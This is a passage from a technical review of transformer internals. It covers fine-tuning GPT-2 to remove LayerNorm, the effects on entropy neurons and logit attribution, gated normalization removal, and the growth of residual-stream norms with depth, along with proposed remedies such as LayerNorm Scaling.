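Ablating entropy neurons can apparently do more than a temperature change, which affects confidence without reordering the tokens. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses prompts that contradict what a model has memorized, and counts how often an ablation makes the model switch between the prompt's answer and the memorized one. Ablating entropy neurons caused more switches than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons. If the answer is the top-ranked token, temperature alone cannot explain a switch. The neurons' small direct effect on the scores, or the fixed bias of the final LayerNorm, might change which of two close candidates ranks higher.

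### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Only one part of LayerNorm, the division by σ, cannot merge into neighbouring weights, because σ differs from token to token. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a constant σ̄, the average over a few prompts:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

The name FakeLN comes from the follow-up work. GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 blocks and one before the unembedding. Replacing all of them with FakeLN at once broke the model, and the loss stayed far above 20 even after further training, compared with about 3 for the intact model. Replacing a few at a time, with some training after each step, sometimes raised the loss to about 20, but it then recovered.

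Heimersheim first removed the LayerNorms before the MLPs, from the first block to the last. He then split each LayerNorm before attention in two, removing it first for the queries and keys and later for the values, which were more sensitive. He removed the final LayerNorm last. The first token of a text and the markers that separate documents have much larger standard deviations than other tokens, so he gave them their own constant and removed this exception at the end. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

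Heimersheim's best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which he fine-tuned it. A control that received the same training but kept its LayerNorms reached 2.966. The original GPT-2 Small had a higher loss than both, 3.095, because it did not receive the extra training. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the losses were 2.900 without LayerNorm, 2.850 for the control and 2.856 for the original. Heimersheim estimates that increasing the loss by 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

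Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from Small to XL, and kept the order of removal. In GPT-2 Small, they removed the first LayerNorm at training step 20 and the last at step 104 of 300. In GPT-2 XL, they removed the last at step 722 of 800. At about half a million tokens per step, the full runs used roughly 160 million tokens for Small and 410 million for XL, which has twelve times as many parameters.

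Heimersheim's procedure did not carry over to the larger models without an addition, an auxiliary loss that makes the standard deviations of different tokens similar:

L_aux = λ · average of (σₜ − σ̂)²

Here σₜ is the standard deviation of the stream at token t, just before the final LayerNorm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target σ̂ is the average of σₜ over the current batch, excluding first tokens and document markers. The penalty applies to every token, so it pulls the excluded tokens towards the level of the others. The penalty fell quickly at the start of training, but the runs remained unstable, and exploding gradients ruined some of them, most often while LayerNorm was being removed for the attention values.

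The table gives the losses on held-out OpenWebText and on a filtered version of the Pile that omits sequences containing tokens not found in OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 | OpenWebText: original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
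| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, removing LayerNorm raised the cross-entropy loss by between 0.014 and 0.067 compared with the control. In GPT-2 XL the difference was 0.025, which means that the probability the model gives the correct token is about 2.5 percent lower on geometric average. On the filtered Pile, the models without LayerNorm do worse than the originals, partly because they were fine-tuned on a narrower collection of text. For GPT-2 Large, the loss is 0.081 higher than the original's without LayerNorm and 0.073 higher in the control.

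The gap to the control stayed roughly constant with longer training, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close. They conclude that LayerNorm makes a small contribution that further fine-tuning cannot replace.

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the difference. They contained combinations of tabs, form feeds or line breaks that were absent from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens after these combinations ran into the millions. A model with its final LayerNorm intact could not have losses this large, because its outputs before the unembedding all lie on one ellipsoid, which limits how large any score can be. When a constant divisor replaces LayerNorm, the scores grow in proportion to the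 length of the residual stream.

### Entropy neurons in the models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through the divisor, a constant divisor should disable them. Baroni and colleagues tested this mainly in GPT-2 Medium. The same three neurons ranked highest in the original, the control and the model without LayerNorm, and they still had long output vectors that lay mostly in the null space of the unembedding. Ablating all three neurons in the original lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. The effect was weaker in the control and absent in the model without LayerNorm.

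This outcome was almost mathematically guaranteed, because a vector in the unembedding's null space cannot change the scores if the divisor is constant. It could have differed only if fine-tuning had rotated the output vectors out of that null space, which did not happen.

The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average output entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons seems to be only part of the reason. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three entropy neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but a difference of 0.06 in loss remained. GPT-2 XL was hardly overconfident without LayerNorm. Its entropy was 2.381, between the control's 2.358 and the original's 2.396, and its calibration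 error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

Models often become more or less confident when developers train them to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) argues that entropy neurons cannot explain this change, because most of them are the same before and after the training and have very similar weights. The dormant neurons weaken that argument, since they show that a neuron's effect doesn't depend only on its weights. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons kept their characteristic weights but lost their entire effect. A neuron with unchanged output weights could also be more active after the training.

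### Which attribution methods became exact

Interpretability researchers use direct logit attribution to estimate how much a single attention head or neuron contributed to a token's logit, which is its score before the softmax. The residual stream is a sum of such contributions, so the method multiplies each one by the unembedding separately. To account for the final LayerNorm, it divides each contribution by the divisor computed from the complete stream, which it treats as a constant. The true direct effect also includes how much the divisor would change if the component were removed.

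A component's direct logit attribution can differ greatly from its true effect. For example, if the stream is (4, 3) and we divide by the norm as before, the first entry becomes 4/5, or 0.8, which we take as the token's score. Direct logit attribution gives the component (0, 3) a contribution of zero. But without this component the stream would be (4, 0) and the score would be 1.0, so its true effect is −0.2. An entropy neuron behaves much like (0, 3), and Stolfo and colleagues point out that direct logit attribution would miss it.

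Baroni and colleagues measured the error between each attention head's attributed contribution and its true effect in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. The error averaged 49 percent of the true effect's size in the original model (95 percent confidence interval: 30 to 66 percent) and 58 percent in the control. It was exactly zero without LayerNorm, because the scores are then a linear function of the stream.

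Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and record how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient, which is faster because the model doesn't have to be run again for every activation. The estimate is accurate only if the network is nearly linear between the original and the copied activation, and Neel Nanda, who proposed the method, had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason. Baroni and colleagues tested the method on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people received an object. The errors were about as large without LayerNorm as with it, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). Most of the error presumably comes from the remaining nonlinear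 parts, such as the softmax in attention and the activation functions of the MLPs.

### Gated removal and the scale anchor

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove normalization gradually and from all chosen layers at the same time. Their TaperNorm mixes the normalized vector with a version rescaled by a constant:

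TaperNorm(x) = g · γ ⊙ x/rms(x) + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ x

The gate g starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls smoothly to 0. The second gain, γ̃, starts as a copy of γ. The constant c is an average of 1/rms(x), weighted toward longer vectors. This choice minimizes the squared error between the two versions when the gate begins to fall. At g = 0, the rescaling no longer depends on the individual token and can merge into the next weight matrix. For GPT-2, they use an equivalent version of LayerNorm.

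The paper's main theoretical point concerns the final normalization. With it in place, the length of the last hidden vector has no influence on the loss, so training has no direct incentive to change that length. Without it, the incentive is to make the vector longer. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that if the correct token has probability p and leads the next-best score by m, then

∇L · x ≤ −(1 − p)m

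where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. The right-hand side is negative, so a small training step lengthens x. With scores of 4, 2 and 0 and the first token correct, the bound is −0.27. Doubling the vector would double the scores to 8, 4 and 0 and raise the probability of the correct token from 0.87 to 0.98, although the model would have learned nothing new about the text. The paper calls this logit chasing, and describes the final normalization as a scale anchor because it prevents it.

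An auxiliary loss can anchor the scale instead. Kanavalau and colleagues penalize the squared distance between each token's scale and a fixed target, the average scale just before the gate starts to fall. Baroni and colleagues use a similar loss but recompute the target for every batch, so the scales of all tokens can grow together without raising the penalty. That might have added to the overconfidence of their GPT-2 Medium, though nobody has tested this.

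Kanavalau and colleagues first trained small models (1 to 30 million parameters) from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Removing every normalization layer except the final one during training raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent. Removing the final one too, with the fixed-target loss as a substitute, raised it by 0.8 to 1.8 percent, excluding one failed run. Without the substitute, the scores grew rapidly, as the theory predicts. The 30-million-parameter model with only its final normalization layer generated text up to 1.18 times as fast as the ordinary version.

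They then applied the method to GPT-2, using Baroni and colleagues' hyperparameters. The table shows the increase in loss on the filtered Pile relative to the fine-tuned control with LayerNorm.

| GPT-2 | Baroni and colleagues, no LayerNorm | Gated, final LayerNorm kept | Gated, no LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Medium | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Large | 0.009 | −0.016 | −0.026 |
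| XL | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

The gated models with a final LayerNorm did better than the earlier ones at every size. The negative values for GPT-2 Large should not count as evidence that removal helps, because Kanavalau and colleagues took the controls from the earlier work instead of training their own, and differences of one or two hundredths may come from training details. In the more reliable comparison, between their own two versions, the final LayerNorm improved results by 0.004 to 0.026 at three of the four sizes and made no difference in GPT-2 Large.

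On the unfiltered Pile, the gated versions of GPT-2 XL had losses of 2.53 with the final LayerNorm and 2.65 without it, compared with 2.47 for the control. Neither loss was close to the earlier average of 130. Removing the final LayerNorm therefore allows such extreme failures but does not always cause them.

### What removal shows about the original models

Heimersheim takes his models' good performance as a sign that LayerNorm does not play an important role in language modelling. Baroni and colleagues make the stronger claim that it "cannot play a substantial role". These results show that a model of GPT-2's size can learn to predict text nearly as well with a constant divisor as with a separate one for each token. They are weaker evidence about how the original models use their per-token divisors.

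If every token had the same standard deviation, LayerNorm and its constant replacement would compute the same thing. Training that makes the standard deviations alike therefore makes LayerNorm redundant, even if it wasn't before. The auxiliary loss is designed to do this, and it had a large effect on the first token of each text. In the original GPT-2 Medium and in the control, that token's norm climbs from about 500 to 3,600 in a single early layer, nearly ten times the norm of other tokens. In the model without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. Baroni and colleagues saw the same levelling in runs without the auxiliary loss, so the constant divisor is enough to cause it.

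Attention also changed when LayerNorm was removed. Many heads in GPT-2 give much of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning, which makes that token an attention sink. In the original, 55.3 percent of heads gave it at least 30 percent of their attention, compared with 45.3 percent without LayerNorm. The models without LayerNorm therefore differ from the originals in more than the missing division, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

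The original models depend on the division in some way, since GPT-2 Small stops working if all its divisors become constant without gradual retraining. This could happen even if the variation in the divisor carries no information, because the weights may be tuned to inputs of a standard size, and errors in size could accumulate over 25 LayerNorms. Gupta and colleagues reported that norms in GPT-2 XL had a standard deviation of about 16 percent of their mean. If the spread before the final LayerNorm is similar, a constant divisor would make the scores about 16 percent too large for a token whose norm is one standard deviation above average. Scores that should be 3.45, 1.72 and 0 would become 4, 2 and 0, raising the top probability from 0.83 to 0.87.

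Experiments on the unaltered models are better evidence of what those models use. When Stolfo and colleagues held the divisor fixed while ablating an entropy neuron, most of the neuron's effect disappeared, so the original GPT-2 Small does adjust its confidence through LayerNorm. The 49 percent error of direct logit attribution supports the same conclusion, because it comes entirely from changes in the divisor that the method ignores. This error is also evidence against Heimersheim's suggestion that treating the divisor as a constant in ordinary models probably misses nothing important.

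LayerNorm's division can matter to the original model and still contribute little to its average loss. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons produced a relative change in entropy about thirty times as large as the relative change in loss. Lowering the model's confidence raises the loss slightly on the many predictions that are right and lowers it a lot on the few that are confidently wrong, so these effects mostly cancel in an average over ordinary text.

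## Norm growth in GPT-2 XL and its explanations

In most trained pre-norm transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, credits Heimersheim and Turner (2023) with observing that this growth is exponential. They studied it most closely in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The growth matters for magnitude codes because a component that stays the same size in the residual stream becomes smaller in each successive layer's normalized input.

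### The 2023 measurement

Heimersheim and Turner had GPT-4 write dozens of passages resembling GPT-2's training data, added a few of their own, and recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer and token. Leaving out the first token, they found that the norm grew by about 4.5 percent a layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over 36 layers this compounds to

1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9

so the norm doubles about every 16 layers. The outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers grew at the same rate as the stream, although attention seemed to fall behind from about layer 30.

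Most of the other models Heimersheim and Turner tried also had long stretches of exponential growth. In the two smallest, GPT-2 Small and its compressed version DistilGPT-2, the growth was faster than exponential. In some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the norm fell in the last two layers, which surprised them because they had expected norms only to grow. The drop may be related to EleutherAI's models using a different vocabulary from GPT-2's, since those layers prepare the stream for the unembedding.

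The first token of each text (here a start-of-text marker) and the padding tokens that bring short texts up to a common length did not follow the trend. Their curves were U-shaped. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the first token also rose very steeply in the early layers.

### How large the updates have to be

Write x for the stream before a layer, u for the combined output of the layer's two sublayers, and φ for the angle between them. The new norm follows from

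|x + u|² = |x|² + 2|x||u| cos φ + |u|²

If the embedding has norm 1 and every layer adds a vector of norm 1 at right angles to the stream, the squared norms add, and Figliolia and Millidge derive a norm of √(1 + l) after l layers. Independent random updates give nearly the same result, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If every update points in the same direction as the stream, the norms themselves add, giving 1 + l. In both cases the relative growth per layer slows with depth, because each new vector is a smaller fraction of the stream.

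Growth at a constant rate requires updates that keep pace with the stream. If |u| is always c times |x|, each layer multiplies the norm by

√(1 + 2c cos φ + c²)

and a constant factor compounds exponentially. The table compares the three cases over the range that Heimersheim and Turner measured.

| Updates | Growth from layer 5 to 6 | Growth from layer 40 to 41 | Total increase, layers 5 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
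| Equal size, orthogonal | 8.0% | 1.2% | 2.6 times |
| Equal size, aligned | 16.7% | 2.4% | 7.0 times |
| Proportional to the norm | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.9 times |

The total increase, 4.9, is weak evidence about the type of growth because it lies between the values for the two kinds of equal-sized update. The steady rate of growth is the evidence that later layers of GPT-2 XL write larger vectors.

How much larger depends on the angle. These are the sizes of u, relative to x, that lengthen the stream by 4.5 percent:

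| cos φ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required size of u | 4.5% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 41.9% |

Heimersheim and Turner used the measured sizes of the sublayer outputs to estimate norm growth in two extreme cases. The norm would have grown far more slowly than it did if the outputs were uncorrelated with the stream, and far faster if they were perfectly aligned with it. The updates in GPT-2 XL must therefore point partly in the direction of the existing stream.

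Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, give a reason why later layers might write larger outputs. After L independent contributions of norm 1, the stream has a norm of about √L, so a layer needs an output of about that size to overwrite it. Taken literally, with every layer adding an orthogonal vector as long as the stream, this would make the norm grow by a factor of √2, or 41 percent, per layer. That is much faster than anyone has measured in GPT-2 XL, where each layer changes the stream by a modest fraction.

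### Linear growth of variance at initialization

Theory predicts a different curve for untrained transformers. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for the mean and variance of the signal after each component of a transformer with random weights. In a pre-norm model, the variance of the stream's entries increases linearly with depth. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues confirmed this in a 192-layer model, and the formulas had a median error of 5.2 percent across their tests on text.

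Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, arrives at the same result with a short recurrence. Let q be the average squared entry of the stream, which is also its variance because the mean is close to zero. The two sublayers change it as follows:

attention: q → q + σ_OV² s

MLP: q → q + ½ σ₂₁²

The constants σ_OV and σ₂₁ give the scale of the random weights, and s is the cosine similarity between the vectors of different tokens. Neither increment depends on the size of the stream, because normalization has removed it from the input. The attention increment depends on s because attention in an untrained model averages over all tokens roughly equally, which cancels their differences. As depth increases, s settles at a fixed value, and from then on each block adds the same amount to q. The derivation assumes that all tokens have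 the same norm and that every pair of tokens has the same similarity. Alekseev's experiments, on vision transformers, mainly tested what the recurrence implies for gradients.

Linear growth of variance corresponds to the first row of the earlier table, since the norm is proportional to the square root of the variance. The theory and the measurement in GPT-2 XL are therefore consistent if training changes the size of what each layer writes. Random weights have the same scale in every layer, but training can make the weights in later layers larger.

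Training doesn't always produce exponential growth. Kedia and colleagues measured a trained model with 48 layers and a width of 1,024, and its variance still followed their linear estimate after 100,000 steps. Linear growth multiplies the variance by about 7 from layer 5 to layer 41, whereas in GPT-2 XL, which also has 48 layers, the variance grew by a factor of about 24. The two models differ in width and in how they were trained, and it is unclear which difference matters. Exponential growth is therefore a common result of training, and the architecture alone does not produce it.

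### Larger weights, or information that passes through LayerNorm

Sublayer outputs grow along with the residual stream, even though normalization removes the stream's length from the sublayers' inputs. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later layers may have larger weights, or some property of the input that survives normalization may make the outputs larger. They suggested that this property could be the number of features present in the vector.

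To illustrate the second idea, suppose an MLP has one neuron for each entry of its input, and each neuron adds a vector of norm 1 when its entry exceeds 1. Suppose also that the two output vectors are at right angles. The inputs (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) both have norm 2, but the first activates one neuron and produces an output of norm 1, while the second activates both and produces an output of norm 1.41. If streams accumulated features from layer to layer, outputs could grow in this way even though the inputs always had the same norm.

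To separate the two ideas, they looked for growth that does not depend on the input. For attention, they multiplied the value and output matrices of each of the 25 heads in a layer and calculated the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which indicates how much the head amplifies a random vector. These norms grew approximately exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the real attention outputs. But when they passed random vectors through all the heads of a layer, the summed output was about five times as large as the real one. This may be because they ignored which tokens the heads attend to. Much of the attention may go to the first token, from which heads might copy relatively little. Random vectors may also be poor substitutes for real ones.

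They fed each layer's MLP random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew at the same exponential rate as the real MLP outputs. Because the inputs had the same distribution in every layer, the growth must come from the weights.

But the norms of the individual MLP weight matrices did not grow at the expected rate. The share of neurons with a positive input did grow exponentially between about layers 5 and 20, even for random vectors. The weights of later layers are apparently arranged so that more neurons activate, which a matrix norm does not capture. These two findings cover different parts of the network, and neither explains the growth between layers 20 and 30. Random vectors also activated about four times as many neurons as real ones, so the kind of input does affect the size of the output. The tests support the first hypothesis without excluding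 a contribution from the second.

According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the norms of the matrices that write to the residual stream grow with depth at a rate similar to the stream's, while the norms of those that read from it stay constant. The MLP matrices of GPT-2 XL don't show this growth, so growing weights do not fully explain the stream's growth in every model.

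The learned gains of the normalization layers are another possible source. Heimersheim and Turner merged each gain into the matrix that follows it before measuring, so larger gains would have looked like larger weights. Franke and colleagues, who trained a model with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, think the gains are the likely cause of the large outputs, since regularization keeps the other weights small. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the gains increase from layer to layer in 16 pretrained language models, with about 99 percent of the dimensions following the same trajectory. The paper interprets this pattern as a code that indicates depth, whereas earlier work treated the growth of the stream as a fault. A shared upward trend would also be the simplest way to make outputs grow with the stream's norm, so the pattern alone does not establish that later computations use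 it as a code.

### Overshadowing and cancelling old content

Heimersheim and Turner also proposed a reason why training might favour norm growth. To remove information that is no longer useful, a layer would have to add the negative of the vector v that holds it. This is difficult because the layer receives v/σ, where σ is LayerNorm's divisor, and would need σ to write a vector of the right size. They argued that it is easier to leave v in place and write everything new 4.5 percent larger, so that the old content fades relative to the rest. They called this their favoured explanation but acknowledged that it was a guess.

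The difficulty of cancelling is smaller than it may seem. Suppose that a layer assumes the average divisor σ̄ and writes −σ̄v/σ. What remains of the old vector is

v (1 − σ̄/σ)

Gupta and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 XL suggest that norms within a layer vary by about 16 percent. If so, one attempt to remove v with a fixed guess leaves 14 percent of v in a token whose norm is 16 percent above average, and −19 percent in a token whose norm is 16 percent below. This removes more than four fifths of the unwanted content for a typical token. By comparison, norm growth of 4.5 percent a layer takes 16 layers to halve a component's relative size and 36 layers to reduce it to a fifth.

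Overshadowing may still be more efficient than canceling features. To cancel a feature, a layer needs weights that detect it and write its negative, whereas larger outputs make all old features fade at once. Useful features fade too, but Heimersheim and Turner suggested that a few circuits might amplify the ones that much later layers need.

The partial alignment of updates with the stream complicates the explanation further, because only new content in other directions dilutes the old. An update that points exactly along the stream adds only length, which the next LayerNorm removes. If the cosine between the update and the stream is 0.3, for example, the stream grows by 4.5 percent when the update is 12.7 percent of its norm. The aligned part of that update lengthens the old content by 3.8 percent, so after normalization the old content shrinks by 0.7 percent in that layer, compared with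 4.3 percent for an orthogonal update. This assumes that the aligned part strengthens all the old content equally. The vectors of different tokens tend to share a common direction, and if the updates mainly strengthen that direction, the information specific to each token would still fade.

A later experiment on GPT-2 XL tested how many previous layers each layer relies on. Turner defined the effective layer horizon as the smallest number k such that a model works essentially as before when each layer receives only the outputs of the previous k layers. With very short horizons the loss was almost 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model, and it fell most steeply as the horizon increased from 10 to 25 layers. GPT-2 Small seemed too small to have such a horizon.

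The fall in loss at longer horizons partly reflects the design of the test. A horizon of 25 leaves the first 25 layers unaffected, so longer horizons disrupt fewer layers as well as preserving older content. The results also fit the modest rate at which norm growth reduces the relative size of earlier content. Content written 10 layers ago still has 64 percent of its original relative size, and after 25 layers it has 33 percent. Content of that size should matter, and removing it did raise the loss.

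The U-shaped curves at the first token and at padding are the best evidence for the idea that an unpredictable divisor discourages cancellation. Neither kind of token can attend to any other, so apart from its position its vector is the same in every text, and a layer could learn the exact divisor and cancel precisely. Heimersheim and Turner suggested a similar explanation for the falling norms in EleutherAI's models, where the layers might predict the divisor well enough to delete some content. But the first token is unusual in other ways, since it often carries massive activations that late layers cancel.

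They initially took weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as evidence that the growth served some useful purpose. Several of the models that showed growth were trained with weight decay (0.1 for OPT and GPT-Neo, 0.01 for Pythia), so growth through larger weights would have incurred a higher penalty in each successive layer. They later added that developers often exempt the gains of normalization layers from weight decay. Growth in the gains would then incur no penalty, so it would not show that the model benefits from it.

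Some of this growth would occur even if it served no purpose. Figliolia and Millidge point out that even an orthogonal update lengthens the stream, and that only updates pointing consistently against the stream could prevent this. In the earlier table, equal-sized orthogonal updates alone account for a 2.6-fold increase in norm between layers 5 and 41. Usefulness therefore has to explain only the remaining factor of about 1.8 and why the growth rate doesn't decline. Updates can also align with the stream without any benefit to the model. Because a sublayer takes the stream as input, its output is likely to resemble the stream somewhat, and Kedia and colleagues report that the covariance between the two was positive in all their experiments.

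### Layer contributions in newer models

The overshadowing explanation implies that layers rarely cancel content at ordinary tokens. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides relevant measurements. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, a pre-norm model with 80 layers and RMSNorm, on ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each layer, they calculated the size of its output relative to the stream, |u|/|x|, and the cosine between the output and the stream.

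The size of the sublayer outputs relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, with the largest drop in attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The stream grew rapidly throughout, but the sublayer outputs grew more slowly, whereas in GPT-2 XL both grew at the same rate.

The cosine was close to zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It was negative for most of the rest of the first half, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing existing features. It became positive around the middle, where the relative size dropped. The other Llama and Qwen models they tested had similar patterns.

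Negative cosines are evidence against the view that layers avoid cancelling. The norm can still grow, because an update lengthens the stream whenever |u|/|x| exceeds −2 cos φ. At a cosine of −0.1, any update larger than 20 percent of the stream's norm lengthens it while removing part of what was there. Llama 3.1 70B may therefore both overwrite and cancel in its first half. However, a single cosine is not enough to identify what the layers remove, which could be a component that all tokens share. Csordás and colleagues also caution that the measure may miss new features written at the same time, and that its interpretation is less certain when features overlap in the same dimensions.

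To test what the small contributions in the second half do, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on the processing of subsequent tokens, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. A layer can therefore be important even if its relative contribution is small, because a small change in the residual stream's direction can still change the final scores.

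The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, but the contributions of later layers stayed more stable in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contributed less than the late ones.

Growth rates also differ widely between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured average increases per layer of 11.1 percent in GPT-2 Small, 7.7 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 32.6 percent in Qwen3-8B-Base. The Qwen3 rate can apply to only a small part of the network, because the norm grew by a factor of 4.4 over the layers examined, and growth at that rate would reach this total in about five layers. The total factor was 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, close to the 4.9 in GPT-2 XL, which has four times as many layers. Two models are not enough to establish a rule, but the similarity would make sense if deeper models spread the same computation over more and smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues found some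 support for this idea. They trained linear maps from the hidden vectors of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of Qwen 2.5 14B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best.

To separate what models learn from what follows from repeated addition, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared the effective depth of trained models with that of copies that had random weights. As a fraction of the number of layers, effective depth never differed by more than 0.018 between the two. Low effective depth in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that training made its late layers ineffective. But training must have produced the sharp drop in layers' relative contributions in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, because with equal-sized orthogonal updates those contributions would decline smoothly, from 15.8 percent of the stream's norm at the 40th layer to 15.6 percent at the 41st.

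## Models trained to limit or enlarge norm growth

Debates about norm growth often merge three claims: that norms grow with depth, that late layers contribute little, and that the first causes the second. The measurements in GPT-2 XL and later models support the first claim. Whether the second holds depends on how contribution is measured, as the layer-skipping tests on Llama 3.1 70B showed. The third is the hardest to test because it requires models whose norms grow by different amounts. Researchers have now trained such models, some with less norm growth than usual and some with more.

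### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that growth is a fault. They found that nearly half the layers in models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families are less effective than expected, and they blame pre-norm. Their argument concerns the Jacobian of a block, which is the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the block's output for a small change in its input. If a sublayer computes x′ = x + F(x/σ), where σ is the divisor of the normalization, its Jacobian is roughly

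J ≈ I + F′/σ

Here I is the identity matrix and F′ is the derivative of F. The formula ignores that σ also changes slightly with x. If σ grows from layer to layer while F′ stays about the same size, J approaches I, so late blocks pass on their input almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove that if the variance grows exponentially, the Jacobian of the whole network stays below a fixed bound however many layers the network has. The proof assumes that inputs and weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero.

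The argument is weak because it combines exponential growth with a constant F′. Exponential growth requires updates that grow about as fast as the stream, so F′ would normally grow about as fast as σ, and F′/σ would not shrink. This is roughly what happens in GPT-2 XL. The argument fits Llama 3.1 70B better, because its sublayer outputs grew more slowly than the stream.

### Scaling each layer's input

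The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by a fixed factor:

h = LayerNorm(x) · 1/√ℓ

The scaling gives layer 4 half its usual input and layer 16 a quarter. Smaller inputs lead to smaller outputs, so the residual stream grows more slowly. In the training runs, the variance after the last layer reached about 175 with pre-norm and about 25 with the scaling.

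It is less clear that this moves late blocks away from the identity, because the factor 1/√ℓ also shrinks the term F′/σ. A fall in variance from 175 to 25 makes σ smaller by a factor of 2.6, which outweighs 1/√ℓ only up to layer 7. Deeper blocks would end up closer to the identity than before unless their weights or gains grew to compensate.

The learned gains do grow. *LayerRoPE*, by Srivastava and Kanan, reports measurements of a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with this remedy. The scaling factor falls to 0.20 by the last layer, but with the learned gains included, the strength of the attention input never fell below about 0.75 of its first-layer value. In the ordinary pre-norm model, it rose to about twice its first-layer value. The scaled model's late layers therefore still had relatively weaker inputs than the ordinary model's, but not nearly as weak as the scaling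 factor alone would make them.

Sun and colleagues report that the scaling improved results at every model size they tried. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 17.02 to 15.71. In a model with 130 million parameters, removing late layers hurt performance more if the model had been trained with the scaling, which suggests these layers had become more useful.

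Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found no such benefit in larger models with much longer training. They compared a scaled model of 1.7 billion parameters with an ordinary one on three diagnostics of depth use:

- The depth score, introduced by Csordás and colleagues, estimates how deep the layers lie that influence the processing of later tokens.
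- The overlap test uses a tuned lens, a small map trained for each layer that turns the stream at that point into an early prediction. It counts how many of the five most likely tokens are the same as in the final prediction.
- The early-exit test measures how accurate these early predictions are on simple problems about assigning values to variables.

If late layers are important, predictions read from early layers should be poor. The scaled model had a lower depth score than the ordinary one, and its predictions matched the final ones and reached peak accuracy at earlier layers. By these measures, it used its late layers less. The pruning test instead measures the damage from removing a layer, so both results can be right.

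The effect on loss also varies. The table gives the improvement over pre-norm, with perplexities converted to losses.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens per parameter (approx.) | Reduction in loss from scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 130 million | 17 | 0.037 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 billion | 9 | 0.080 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 | 0.19 |
| *LayerRoPE* | 6.7 billion | 2 | 0.081 |
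| Kapl and colleagues | 360 million | 556 | 0.02 |
| Kapl and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 235 | −0.01 |

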